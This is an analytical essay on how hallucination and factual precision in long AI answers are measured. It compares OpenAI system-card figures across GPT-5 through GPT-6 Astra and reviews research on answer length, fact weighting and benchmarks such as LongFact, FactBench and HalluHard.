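Both GPT-5 models made fewer wrong claims than their predecessors, but also fewer correct ones. This was a good trade for gpt-5-thinking, which made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per answer and only 0.5 fewer correct ones. By contrast, gpt-5-main made 0.4 fewer wrong claims and 0.9 fewer correct ones, so it lost more than two correct claims for each wrong one it avoided. Its error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but it made 38% fewer wrong claims because its answers also contained fewer claims overall.

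In BeQu, newer GPT models mostly stated more facts. But BeQu's prompts call for every fact a model can give about a subject. ChatGPT users often want something brief, so a shorter answer may suit them better, and leaving out a correct claim matters only if the user needed it.

Major errors fell faster than errors overall. If no answer contained more than one, major errors made up about 20% of o3's wrong claims and 14% of gpt-5-thinking's; if some answers contained several, the shares were higher. OpenAI does not define "major error" in the card, so readers cannot tell how serious the remaining ones are.

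Error rates were also much higher on ChatGPT users' prompts than on the public ones. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with at most 1.0% on the public prompts. o3's error rate was 2.8 times as high as gpt-5-thinking's, down from more than five times on the public prompts. ChatGPT users may ask harder questions than those in LongFact, or this grader may be stricter. If the grader marked correct claims as wrong, that would raise both models' rates and so reduce the ratio between them.

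### The 75% agreement with people

OpenAI tested this second grader by having people judge claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more genuine errors than the people did.

A 25% disagreement rate between people and the grader is surprisingly high for answers with so few errors. The grader rejected 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. Even if people accepted all of those, they would have had to reject another 20.5% of claims that the grader accepted to reach 25%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation shows that people would have had to reject at least 12.1%.

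Either people rejected many correct claims, or the sample contained more doubtful claims than ordinary answers do. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the sample or how many claims the sample contained. It also gives no separate rates for false alarms and missed errors, so outsiders cannot use the 75% figure to correct the published results.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, again uses prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. It describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five fields: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events.

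The card gives the overall results only as charts. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, a news report and so a second-hand source, lists these values:

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are wrong | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

If these values are right, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than both. The size of the improvement again depends on the baseline. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Aigazine's figures give a similar drop of 34% from GPT-5.1 Thinking, but only 21% from GPT-5 Thinking.

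GPT-5 Thinking's results had also changed since August. Its share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed a little, but a better or worse model would normally move both measures in the same direction.

Longer answers could explain why the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with major errors moved in opposite directions. The August answers contained about 7.5 claims each. If 1.1% of claims were wrong and 14% of those errors were still major, answers would need about 47 claims each for 7.3% of them to contain a major error. A grader that split answers into smaller claims would also raise the number of claims per answer. OpenAI ran the tests for the launch post with a search tool and the maximum reasoning effort, which may have produced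 longer answers.

### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no section on factual errors. OpenAI returned to the subject in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), using conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to produce errors, and it warns that they do not represent ordinary use.

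Testing models on flagged conversations probably favors new models over old ones. Each conversation was included because an earlier model got something wrong, and that model may well repeat the mistake when OpenAI runs it again. A new model with the same overall error rate would make some of its mistakes in conversations the test doesn't include. In a later card, OpenAI makes a similar point about another test, saying that older models did badly partly because the prompts were designed to make them fail. Flagged conversations also include only errors that someone noticed, so they may contain few of the plausible mistakes that readers miss.

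OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" and that its answers contain an error 3% less often. It attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer than GPT-5.4. A simple formula shows how this could happen. If each of n claims has an independent chance e of being wrong, then:

share of answers with at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The table assumes that the older model makes 10 claims per answer, that 5% of them are wrong, and that "23%" means a 23% lower error rate.

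| | Wrong claims | Claims per answer | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 10 | 40.1% |
| Newer model, same length | 3.85% | 10 | 32.5% |
| Newer model, more claims | 3.85% | 12.6 | 39.0% |

If answers stayed the same length, the share containing an error would fall by 19%. With 26% more claims per answer, it falls by only about 3%, as OpenAI reports. The average answer would then contain 12.1 correct claims instead of 9.5, and still about 0.5 wrong ones. A user who wants detail would be better off, even though almost as many answers would contain an error.

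The required increase in length depends on the starting error rate, which could be much higher for flagged conversations. If 30% of claims were wrong, 97% of the older model's 10-claim answers would contain an error. Cutting the error rate by 23% would then barely change that share, and 9% more claims per answer would be enough to produce OpenAI's result. Errors that cluster in the same answers would have a similar effect, because an answer that improves from six errors to four still counts as an answer with an error.

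The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for example from 70% to 86%. That is possible only if the older model's precision was 81% or lower. In this example, the error rate would fall by more than half, from 30% to 14%. For the share of answers with an error to fall by only 3%, answers would then have to grow from 10 claims to about 19. OpenAI more likely meant that the error rate fell by 23%, but it does not say so in the text.

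### From GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has tested ChatGPT's faster "Instant" models separately. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, covers three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly better than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three, especially the last.

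In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the smaller Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI measured errors per claim and per answer but doesn't specify in the text which measure these reductions describe.

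Shorter answers probably account for only a small part of Sol's improvement. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, 21% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If Sol's answers on the factual tests were also 21% shorter and errors per character stayed the same, it would make 21% fewer errors, well short of 60%. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length because longer answers can earn more points, but it describes no such adjustment for its factual tests.

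An earlier version of Sol showed a much smaller gain, though against the full GPT-5.5 rather than the Instant model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) reports that it made only "slightly fewer" factual errors in a comparison limited to flagged conversations. Larger models also tended to make fewer errors than smaller ones.

The June card no longer reports the error rate per claim, but it adds the share of answers that repeat the specific error a user had flagged. Sol repeated these errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5. A model can avoid a known mistake by giving the correct fact, leaving the fact out, or making a different mistake. The share of answers with any error would reveal only a different mistake, so neither measure shows whether the answer became less informative.

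OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. On HealthBench, Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters and Sol's averaged 1,764. If their answers in the flagged conversations were also similar in length, Astra did not reduce its errors simply by writing less, though answers of equal length can contain different numbers of claims.

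The next table shows how the measures changed from one card to the next.

| Model and date | Prompts | Wrong claims reported? | Answers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | LongFact and FActScore | Yes | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical conversations | Yes | With a major error |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical conversations | Yes | With a major error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged conversations | Yes | With any error |
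| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Three difficult sets | Yes | With any error |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Flagged conversations | No | With any error, or repeating the flagged one |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Three difficult sets | Yes | With any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations | No | With any error, or repeating the flagged one |

The improvements come from different prompts and measures, so multiplying them together would not give the total progress since GPT-5. The GPT-5 chart shows counts of correct claims per answer, but the text of the later cards includes no such counts, only a general statement that GPT-5.5 makes more claims than GPT-5.4.

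### The changing figures for Astra's launch

OpenAI twice changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for *Fortune*. The first copies gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later the same day gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day OpenAI had restored the original figures.

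Both models' rates fell by two to three percentage points, but the drop was proportionally larger for Astra, whose rate was already lower. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's by the original figures and 79% lower by the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run. Random variation of that size could hide the difference between two models with error rates of a few per cent.

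Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how much a rate such as 4.2% might shift by chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes to scores were normal but wanted companies to explain what had changed in a test whenever they revised a result.

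### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to publish a comparable series of error rates per claim for long answers. Google's closest equivalent is the FACTS Leaderboard by Cheng and colleagues, but its judge passes or fails each long answer as a whole instead of calculating the share of wrong claims.

The best available evidence on long answers by Claude and Gemini models comes from outside tests such as BeQu and HalluHard. Unlike OpenAI's factual tests, these apply the same procedure to several companies' models. But outside researchers cannot use private ChatGPT conversations, so they cannot directly check whether OpenAI's reported gains hold for the questions its users ask.

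## Experiments that change the length of the answer

A newer model may make fewer errors per claim because it knows more or because it writes less, and companies' figures rarely show which. Some newer models, such as GPT-5.5, write more. To measure the effect of length, researchers keep the model fixed and change only how much it writes. Precision usually falls as answers get longer, by a few percentage points for some models and by almost 20 for others.

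### Why longer answers are less precise

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore study and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They asked for 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Their software checks each fact against Wikipedia and runs a Google search only if Wikipedia does not support it. The software's verdicts matched human judgments on 89% of 786 facts.

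Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. A rough calculation shows how precise the added text was. If a 500-word biography is a 100-word one with more text added, and facts increase in step with words, the precision of the extra 400 words is:

(5 × 90.5 − 94.5) ÷ 4 = 89.5%

The added text therefore had an error rate of 10.5%, almost twice the 5.5% of the first 100 words. The same method gives error rates of 10.1% for the second 100 words and 10.6% for the last 300. The error rate seems to rise after the first 100 words and then stay roughly steady, rather than keep climbing.

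The drop in precision in longer answers has three plausible causes. Early mistakes may lead to later ones, as the FActScore study suggested; the growing text may make facts harder to recall; or the model may run out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues tested all three on biographies.

The first test of whether errors spread was how often they occurred close together. The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was about 0.1, and it was near zero for facts further apart. A correlation of 0.1 is weak but not negligible. At an overall error rate of 9%, it means that a fact is wrong about 18% of the time after an error and 8% after a supported fact. Neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence, so some of this difference may reflect a difficult topic rather than errors spreading.

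They then planted errors in the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but that of the second fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Everything after the first sentence was 91.2% precise, slightly better than the 90.8% with the original opening. However, later sentences depend little on a birth date, so a false profession might reduce their precision more.

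To test whether earlier text affects precision, the researchers had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words about their career. The career section had a precision of 92% to 93% regardless of how much came before it. A few hundred words of earlier text therefore make no noticeable difference, although several thousand might.

The last experiment kept the total length fixed and changed how deeply GPT-4o had to cover each topic. The model wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Across all prompts, both conditions covered the same topics in the same number of words. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics per answer. For early life and personal life, it was 85.4% with two topics and 82.5% with one. Doubling the words on each topic lowered precision more than lengthening a whole biography from 200 to 500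 words, which lowered it by 1.7 points.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that factual precision falls in longer answers mainly because the model runs out of well-known facts. Their results support this for GPT-4o, the only model they tested. Part of the measured decline could still come from the verifier, because the obscure details in a longer answer are harder to confirm even when they are true.

This explanation does not fit every kind of long text. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that summaries of long documents also become less faithful towards the end, for example in 800-word summaries. The document supplies all the facts, so the model cannot have run out of remembered ones. Text length may matter more there than in a biography written from memory, because the model has much more text to work with.

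### Asking for more facts

Giordano and Razniewski changed the number of facts that BeQu's prompt mentions for popular and less popular subjects. The table shows five of the seven ranges they tried.

| Facts requested (popular / less popular) | GPT-5.4: facts listed | Precision | Recall | DeepSeek V3.2: facts listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 / 1 | 11.4 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 11.3 | 68.6% | 19.6% |
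| 10–20 / 1–2 | 13.4 | 80.1% | 20.5% | 16.4 | 63.8% | 20.9% |
| 33–66 / 3–7 | 23.8 | 72.0% | 27.9% | 38.5 | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| 50–100 / 5–10 | 24.1 | 71.0% | 25.9% | 36.0 | 54.4% | 26.7% |
| 100–200 / 10–20 | 26.0 | 71.5% | 27.4% | 56.1 | 49.4% | 27.2% |

GPT-5.4's recall rose from about 21% to 27%, and its precision fell from about 78% to between 71% and 73%. Almost all of the change came between the second and fourth ranges. After that, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each precision figure is based on 1,000 sampled facts. The model also followed the request only loosely. For popular subjects, the largest range was 20 times the smallest, but GPT-5.4's lists little more than doubled in length.

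Multiplying list length by precision gives a rough estimate of how many of the extra facts were supported. Between the smallest range and the largest, GPT-5.4 added about ten supported facts and five unsupported ones per subject, so about 67% of the additions were supported. DeepSeek V3.2 added about 20 supported facts and 25 unsupported ones, or 45% supported. Llama 4 Scout's recall never exceeded 7.4%, whatever the prompt requested.

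Recall grew much more slowly than the number of supported facts. For GPT-5.4, that number about doubled, but recall rose by only a third. Some of the later facts may repeat earlier ones in different words, and others are probably details that the reference facts do not include.

### Asking for more reasoning

A higher reasoning setting can also lengthen an answer. Giordano and Razniewski tested three models at three levels of reasoning effort and requested the same number of facts each time.

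| Model | Effort | Facts per subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Low | 11.0 | 85.3% | 17.2% |
| | Medium | 18.6 | 79.7% | 24.7% |
| | High | 23.3 | 76.9% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 21.5 | 83.5% | 24.4% |
| | Medium | 20.9 | 84.2% | 26.5% |
| | High | 22.9 | 85.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 10.5 | 92.2% | 23.5% |
| | Medium | 13.0 | 87.9% | 26.2% |
| | High | 14.6 | 88.6% | 24.5% |

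At higher effort, Opus listed more facts, with higher recall and lower precision. It returned empty lists for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. The lists that were no longer empty account for only a small part of the increase in facts, because Opus's lists for the other subjects also grew by more than half. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that effort mainly increases how much of its knowledge Opus states. The other two models barely changed, and their F1 scores varied by at most 0.03.

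Switching reasoning on may matter more for GPT-5.4 than increasing it. In the experiment on the number of facts, which ran without reasoning, GPT-5.4's precision was 71.0% with the standard prompt (50–100 / 5–10). With the same prompt and medium effort, precision was 84.2% and recall was about the same. Reasoning seems to have cut unsupported facts from about seven per subject to three without reducing the number of supported ones. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but another run without reasoning gave almost the same precision as the first, 70.9%.

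### Methods that control the trade-off

Users might want to set the balance themselves, for example by asking for a biography in which at least 90% of the facts are correct. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow such requests. They made the training examples in five steps:

1. Mistral writes a biography with no accuracy target.
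2. GPT-4 splits it into atomic facts.
3. Mistral judges whether each fact is true or false, and the probability it gives to "True" becomes its confidence in that fact.
4. The software removes facts, starting with the least confident, until the share that Wikipedia supports reaches the target.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

The researchers repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%, producing 3,302 training examples about 450 people. They then tested the model on 183 other people. The table shows how often its biographies met the target.

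| | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, no extra training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, with extra training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Stating a target had no useful effect on the untrained model. Training helped, but even the trained model missed its target more than three quarters of the time. Its biographies became more accurate on average as the target rose, but a user who wanted 80% or 90% would still have had a better chance of getting it by asking for 100%, because a fully correct biography also meets the lower targets. Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model generally gave slightly more facts than the untrained one at the same precision.

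*Only Say What You Know* applies a similar idea to models that reason before they answer. The researchers let a model write its reasoning and answer, then used VeriScore to calculate the share of claims in each reasoning step that a web search supported. They labelled a step "reliable" if that share reached a threshold and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer using only facts from reliable steps. After training on these examples, the model labels its own steps as it reasons and leaves doubtful material out of its answer. In a second stage, smaller models write their own answers and a larger trained model guides their word choice.

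When the researchers switched some labels from unreliable to reliable, the model wrote longer answers, and the opposite change made them shorter.

For Qwen3-8B, the first stage raised average precision on five benchmarks from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. The second stage raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision slightly, to 69.7%. The 4B and 14B models also gained about ten points of precision and lost one or two points of recall. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the gains may look larger than they would with another verifier.

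The small loss of recall is surprising because the Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter. If claims had decreased in proportion to length, Qwen3-8B's answers would have contained almost 60% fewer supported claims. Perhaps the model removed mostly padding. But recall here counts supported claims only up to K, so a very long answer can lose many correct facts without lowering its score.

The paper gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Let p be the probability that a statement is correct, u₁ the benefit of including a correct one and u₂ the harm of including a wrong one. Including it is worthwhile if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm:

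p × u₁ ≥ (1 − p) × u₂, or p ≥ u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂)

If an error does as much harm as a correct fact does good, extra facts are worth having when more than 50% of them are correct. If an error does nine times as much harm, more than 90% must be correct. About 67% of the extra facts that GPT-5.4 listed in BeQu were supported, so they were worth having if an error does less than twice as much harm as a correct fact does good. DeepSeek V3.2's extra facts were worth having only if an error does less harm than a correct fact does good.

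### Whether shorter answers lose trivial or central facts

Counting facts does not show whether a shorter answer has lost anything important. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) collected long answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove or falsify the most important information in each. One altered answer, for example, gave Geronimo's tribe as the Sioux instead of the Apache. Removing the key information left FActScore about the same, and falsifying it lowered the score by only 5% to 7%. Wanner and colleagues therefore propose calculating precision and recall using only the facts that a language model labels as vital to the question.

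Jafari and colleagues keep all the reference facts and turn their 1-to-5 ratings into weights. If r is a fact's rating for relevance and s its rating for importance to the topic, its weight is:

w = α(r − 1) ÷ 4 + β(s − 1) ÷ 4

The constants α and β set how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that an answer covers, divided by the total weight of the reference facts. For example, a question might have two central facts, rated 5 on both scales, and eight minor ones, rated 2 on both. If both constants are 1, the central facts weigh 2 each and the minor ones 0.5 each, for a total of 8. An answer with just the two central facts has a plain recall of 20% and a weighted recall of 50%. An answer with four minor facts has a plain recall of 40% but a weighted recall of 25%.

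Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered the few most important facts better than the full set. Writing more did not necessarily improve coverage of the rest. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but their plain recall was similar, at 44.4% and 42.6%, and Gemini's precision was ten points lower.

Ning and colleagues weight each fact according to how many reference models include it. This method needs no ratings, but a central fact gets no weight if none of those models include it.

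Summaries provide the most direct evidence of what models leave out when they write less. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise clinical trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. Even at 10 words, the trial summaries usually gave the focus of the study and the condition being treated, while the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly at 100 words or more. So models tend to drop technical details first. But what they kept matched the priorities of 18 human experts only weakly, so a short summary may leave out something a specialist considers essential.

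Shorter answers from memory probably lose mostly minor facts as well. GPT-5.4's shortest lists in BeQu contained about half as many supported facts as its longest but had three quarters of their recall, which suggests that it first lists the facts that sources mention most. Methods that remove facts by confidence may instead cut a central fact in which the model has low confidence, such as the year someone took office, and keep a trivial one in which it has high confidence. The results for both training methods only count the facts that remain, so they do not show how often this happens.

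### How to compare two models fairly

Comparing models at their usual answer lengths mixes up what they know with how much they write. At low effort in BeQu, Opus had slightly higher precision than GPT-5.4, 85.3% against 83.5%, but it listed about half as many facts. At high effort, both listed about 23 facts, and GPT-5.4 had higher precision, 85.1% against 76.9%.

One fair method is to compare precision at equal claim counts. Researchers ask each model for answers of several lengths, count the claims, and compare answers with the same number. Models given the same instruction can produce very different numbers of claims. In response to the same request, GPT-5.4 listed 26 facts and DeepSeek V3.2 listed 56. Answers with equal word counts can also differ in how much information they convey. In 200-word summaries of clinical trials, GPT-4o conveyed 81% of the relevant information and Llama 3.1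 conveyed 71%.

The counts should also match for each subject, not just on average. At high effort, Opus listed slightly fewer supported facts than GPT-5.4 but had higher recall, 30.6% against 26.0%. Opus returned 15 empty lists, while GPT-5.4 returned at least 46. A few basic facts about another subject probably add more to recall than further details about one already covered.

When existing answers differ in length, researchers can adjust the scores statistically. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared answers based on retrieved documents under concise, neutral and verbose conditions, with 50 answers for each. The concise answers seemed more faithful to the documents than the verbose ones. After the researchers removed the part of each score that length could predict, the order reversed, with 0.824 for verbose answers, 0.791 for neutral and 0.714 for concise.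 This correction is less reliable than comparing answers of the same length, because if few concise answers are as long as the verbose ones, the result depends heavily on the line fitted between length and score.

Plotting each model's precision against its recall at every length tested gives the fullest comparison. In the BeQu experiment on the number of facts, GPT-5.4 was about 14 to 22 points more precise than DeepSeek V3.2 wherever their recall was similar. In the experiment on reasoning effort, neither GPT-5.4 nor Opus was clearly better. GPT-5.4 was more precise at a recall of about 25%, but only Opus reached a recall of 30%.

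## Beyond biographies: open subjects and real user questions

In many tests of long answers, a model describes a named person, place or thing. People also ask chatbots for travel plans, medical advice and product comparisons, and researchers have built several prompt sets that include more of these requests. The same model can score very differently on them. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got about 1% of its claims wrong on one set, while 87% of its claims failed the check on part of another. Different rules for judging a claim probably explain most of that gap.

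### Why biographies are easy to check

A biography has one subject, so a search for the person's name finds most of the evidence. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to other subjects. (This is not the team that studied answer length.) The researchers took names of people, companies, places, software and other things from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten web pages about each. They inspected 100 of the names, and all were unambiguous and had relevant pages.

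Facts about people are relatively easy to check, but 13 of the 15 models that Zhao and colleagues tested had lower precision on people than on culture, geography, computing or finance. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on people and 94.6% on culture, and the small Mistral 7B scored 58.9% on people and 86.0% on computing. The two exceptions, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, declined to answer most often, so they may have skipped the people they would have described least accurately.

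### What goes wrong with open questions

A single page rarely settles the answer to an open question, and many prompts don't ask for facts. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted about 152,000 real chatbot prompts and found that 45.8% called for answers that could be checked with a web search. The most common requests in their final set were for travel itineraries (8.9%), medical information (6.5%) and recipes (4.9%).

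Answers to such requests mix facts with judgements. Llama 3.1 405B called a handbook for the Debian operating system "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, and the checking software could not determine whether that was true. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B called the same book a guidebook, which the software accepted. Other claims are too vague to settle. A checker must decide what counts as small before judging whether two graphics cards have a "relatively small" difference in memory bandwidth.

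Another reason local recommendations are hard to confirm is that good evidence may be scarce. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues asked for restaurants in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, GPT-4o gave a list they describe as entirely invented. But at least one name on it, Juchunyuan, belongs to a well-known old restaurant in the city. Gemini 1.5 Pro asked about budget and cuisine instead of answering. That may be the most useful reply, but it contains no claims to score.

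Sources can also contradict one another. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported facts from two models that search the web, and traced about 18% of them to conflicting pages. For example, the computer scientist Dongmei Zhang was an assistant managing director at Microsoft Research Asia according to one page and a deputy managing director according to another. Disputed matters are easier to check if the question is about what people have said. One LongWiki prompt is about how critics and the media reacted to the artwork *Comedian*, and a checker can use Wikipedia to confirm that a critic held a view without deciding whether the critic was right.

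Only one of the 119 facts was out of date, but prompt sets mostly avoid facts that change. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues favoured prompts that did not need live data, and Fan and colleagues based HalluHard's research questions on papers published no later than 2023. Outdated facts are probably a bigger problem in answers about prices, news or software versions.

Many claims that software cannot settle are true. Two annotators reviewed 570 undecided claims from answers to FactBench prompts and found that 57% were factual, averaged over four models. The share was 68% for GPT-4o and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so counting every undecided claim as an error would penalize GPT-4o more. People also find open answers harder to judge than biographies. In a separate test on 4,467 claims, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a claim was factual, with a kappa of 0.57. The comparable kappa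 for biographies is roughly 0.73.

### How five test sets get their prompts

| Set | Prompts | Where they come from | What claims are checked against | Models in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 2,280 | A model wrote them on 38 topics that people chose | Google results | GPT, Claude, Gemini and PaLM-2 |
| LongWiki | 250 per run | A model writes them from sections of Wikipedia pages | Wikipedia | 13 |
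| WildHallucinations | 7,919 | One fixed question about names from real chats | Web pages collected in advance | 15 |
| FactBench | 1,000 | Real prompts that earlier models answered badly | Google results | 4 |
| HalluHard | 950 | Legal questions, research abstracts, medical guidelines and coding tasks | The source that the answer cites | 17 configurations |

The wording of a prompt determines how much choice a model has over which facts to include. WildHallucinations prompts request a paragraph on what the model knows about a name, so the model can pick facts it has high confidence in. LongWiki prompts request particular details, such as the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. GPT-4o's precision was 92.3% on WildHallucinations and 71.0% on LongWiki.

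LongWiki's lower scores more likely reflect its specific questions and its reliance on Wikipedia alone, where the software sometimes fails to find the evidence. Obscure subjects probably don't explain the difference, because Bang and colleagues ranked Wikipedia pages by how central they are in the network of links and used only the five most prominent of ten levels. In WildHallucinations, 52% of the names have no Wikipedia page.

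FactBench is the only one of the five sets whose designers chose prompts by how badly models had answered them. The conversations already contained answers from models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored each answer with this formula and kept the prompts with the highest scores:

score = (unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecided claims) ÷ √(all verifiable claims)

The square root favours prompts that lead to long answers. An answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 10 scores 0.63, while one with 8 out of 40 scores 1.26, although both have a precision of 80%. The set may therefore contain more prompts for lists and itineraries than it would if prompts were selected by precision alone.

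The researchers divided the prompts into hard, moderate and easy tiers by the strength of the model that originally answered them. The hard tier holds prompts on which the strongest models did badly. Newer models also did worse on this tier. GPT-4o's precision fell from 91.6% on the easy tier to 80.7% on the moderate one and 75.7% on the hard one. Choosing prompts by past failures can evidently change a score by about 16 points, even with the same checker.

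Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult instead of selecting prompts that models had failed. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, a language model playing the user writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. For legal, research and medical questions, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

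### Why one model scores 1% on one set and 87% on another

The table shows error rates for gpt-5-thinking without web search. OpenAI reported the LongFact figures in its system card for GPT-5.

| Test | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | The grader finds a claim false | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | The grader finds a claim false | 1.4% |
| HalluHard, legal cases | The cited source is wrong or does not fully support the claim | 46.9% |
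| HalluHard, medical guidelines | As above | 83.8% |
| HalluHard, research questions | As above | 87.3% |
| HalluHard, coding | An answer contains any invented package, function or argument | 41.2% |

The unit of scoring doesn't explain this gap, although it can produce one this large. Zhao and colleagues scored the same answers both by claim and as a whole, using 5,891 names for which all five leading models gave an answer. GPT-4o's precision was 95.1%, but only 39.7% of its answers were correct in every claim. At about 27 facts per answer, independent errors would leave only 26% of answers fully correct, so the errors must cluster in some answers. HalluHard scores whole answers only for coding, where gpt-5-thinking's rate was lowest. The model's much higher rates on research and medical questions are shares of claims, as on LongFact.

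Conversation length also explains only part of the gap. HalluHard's error rates rose from turn to turn on legal, research and medical questions, but gpt-5-thinking's error rate on research questions averaged 87.3% over three turns. Assuming each turn had a similar number of claims, about 62% of first-turn claims must have failed even if every claim in the later two turns did.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, but repeated false references probably explain little of it for most models. Five of the seven models examined reused fewer than 10% of their incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, though GPT-5.2 reused 20%. The rise may also come from users asking for finer detail in follow-up questions. In coding, where conversations tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, error rates fell over time.

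HalluHard is also harder when the material is obscure. GPT-5 invented something in 28.7% of its answers about Python, a widely used programming language, and in 62.0% of those about Elixir, a much less common one. A typical invention is a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, a function that doesn't exist. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models were more likely to decline questions about things that don't exist than questions about real but little-known papers and artworks. They may recognise just enough about an obscure paper to attempt a guess.

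Yet some of HalluHard's questions are ordinary textbook material, such as how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, handles incomplete observations, or how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer. A model that gets 99% of its claims right on LongFact could probably explain both fairly accurately, so the subject matter alone is unlikely to produce failure rates above 80%.

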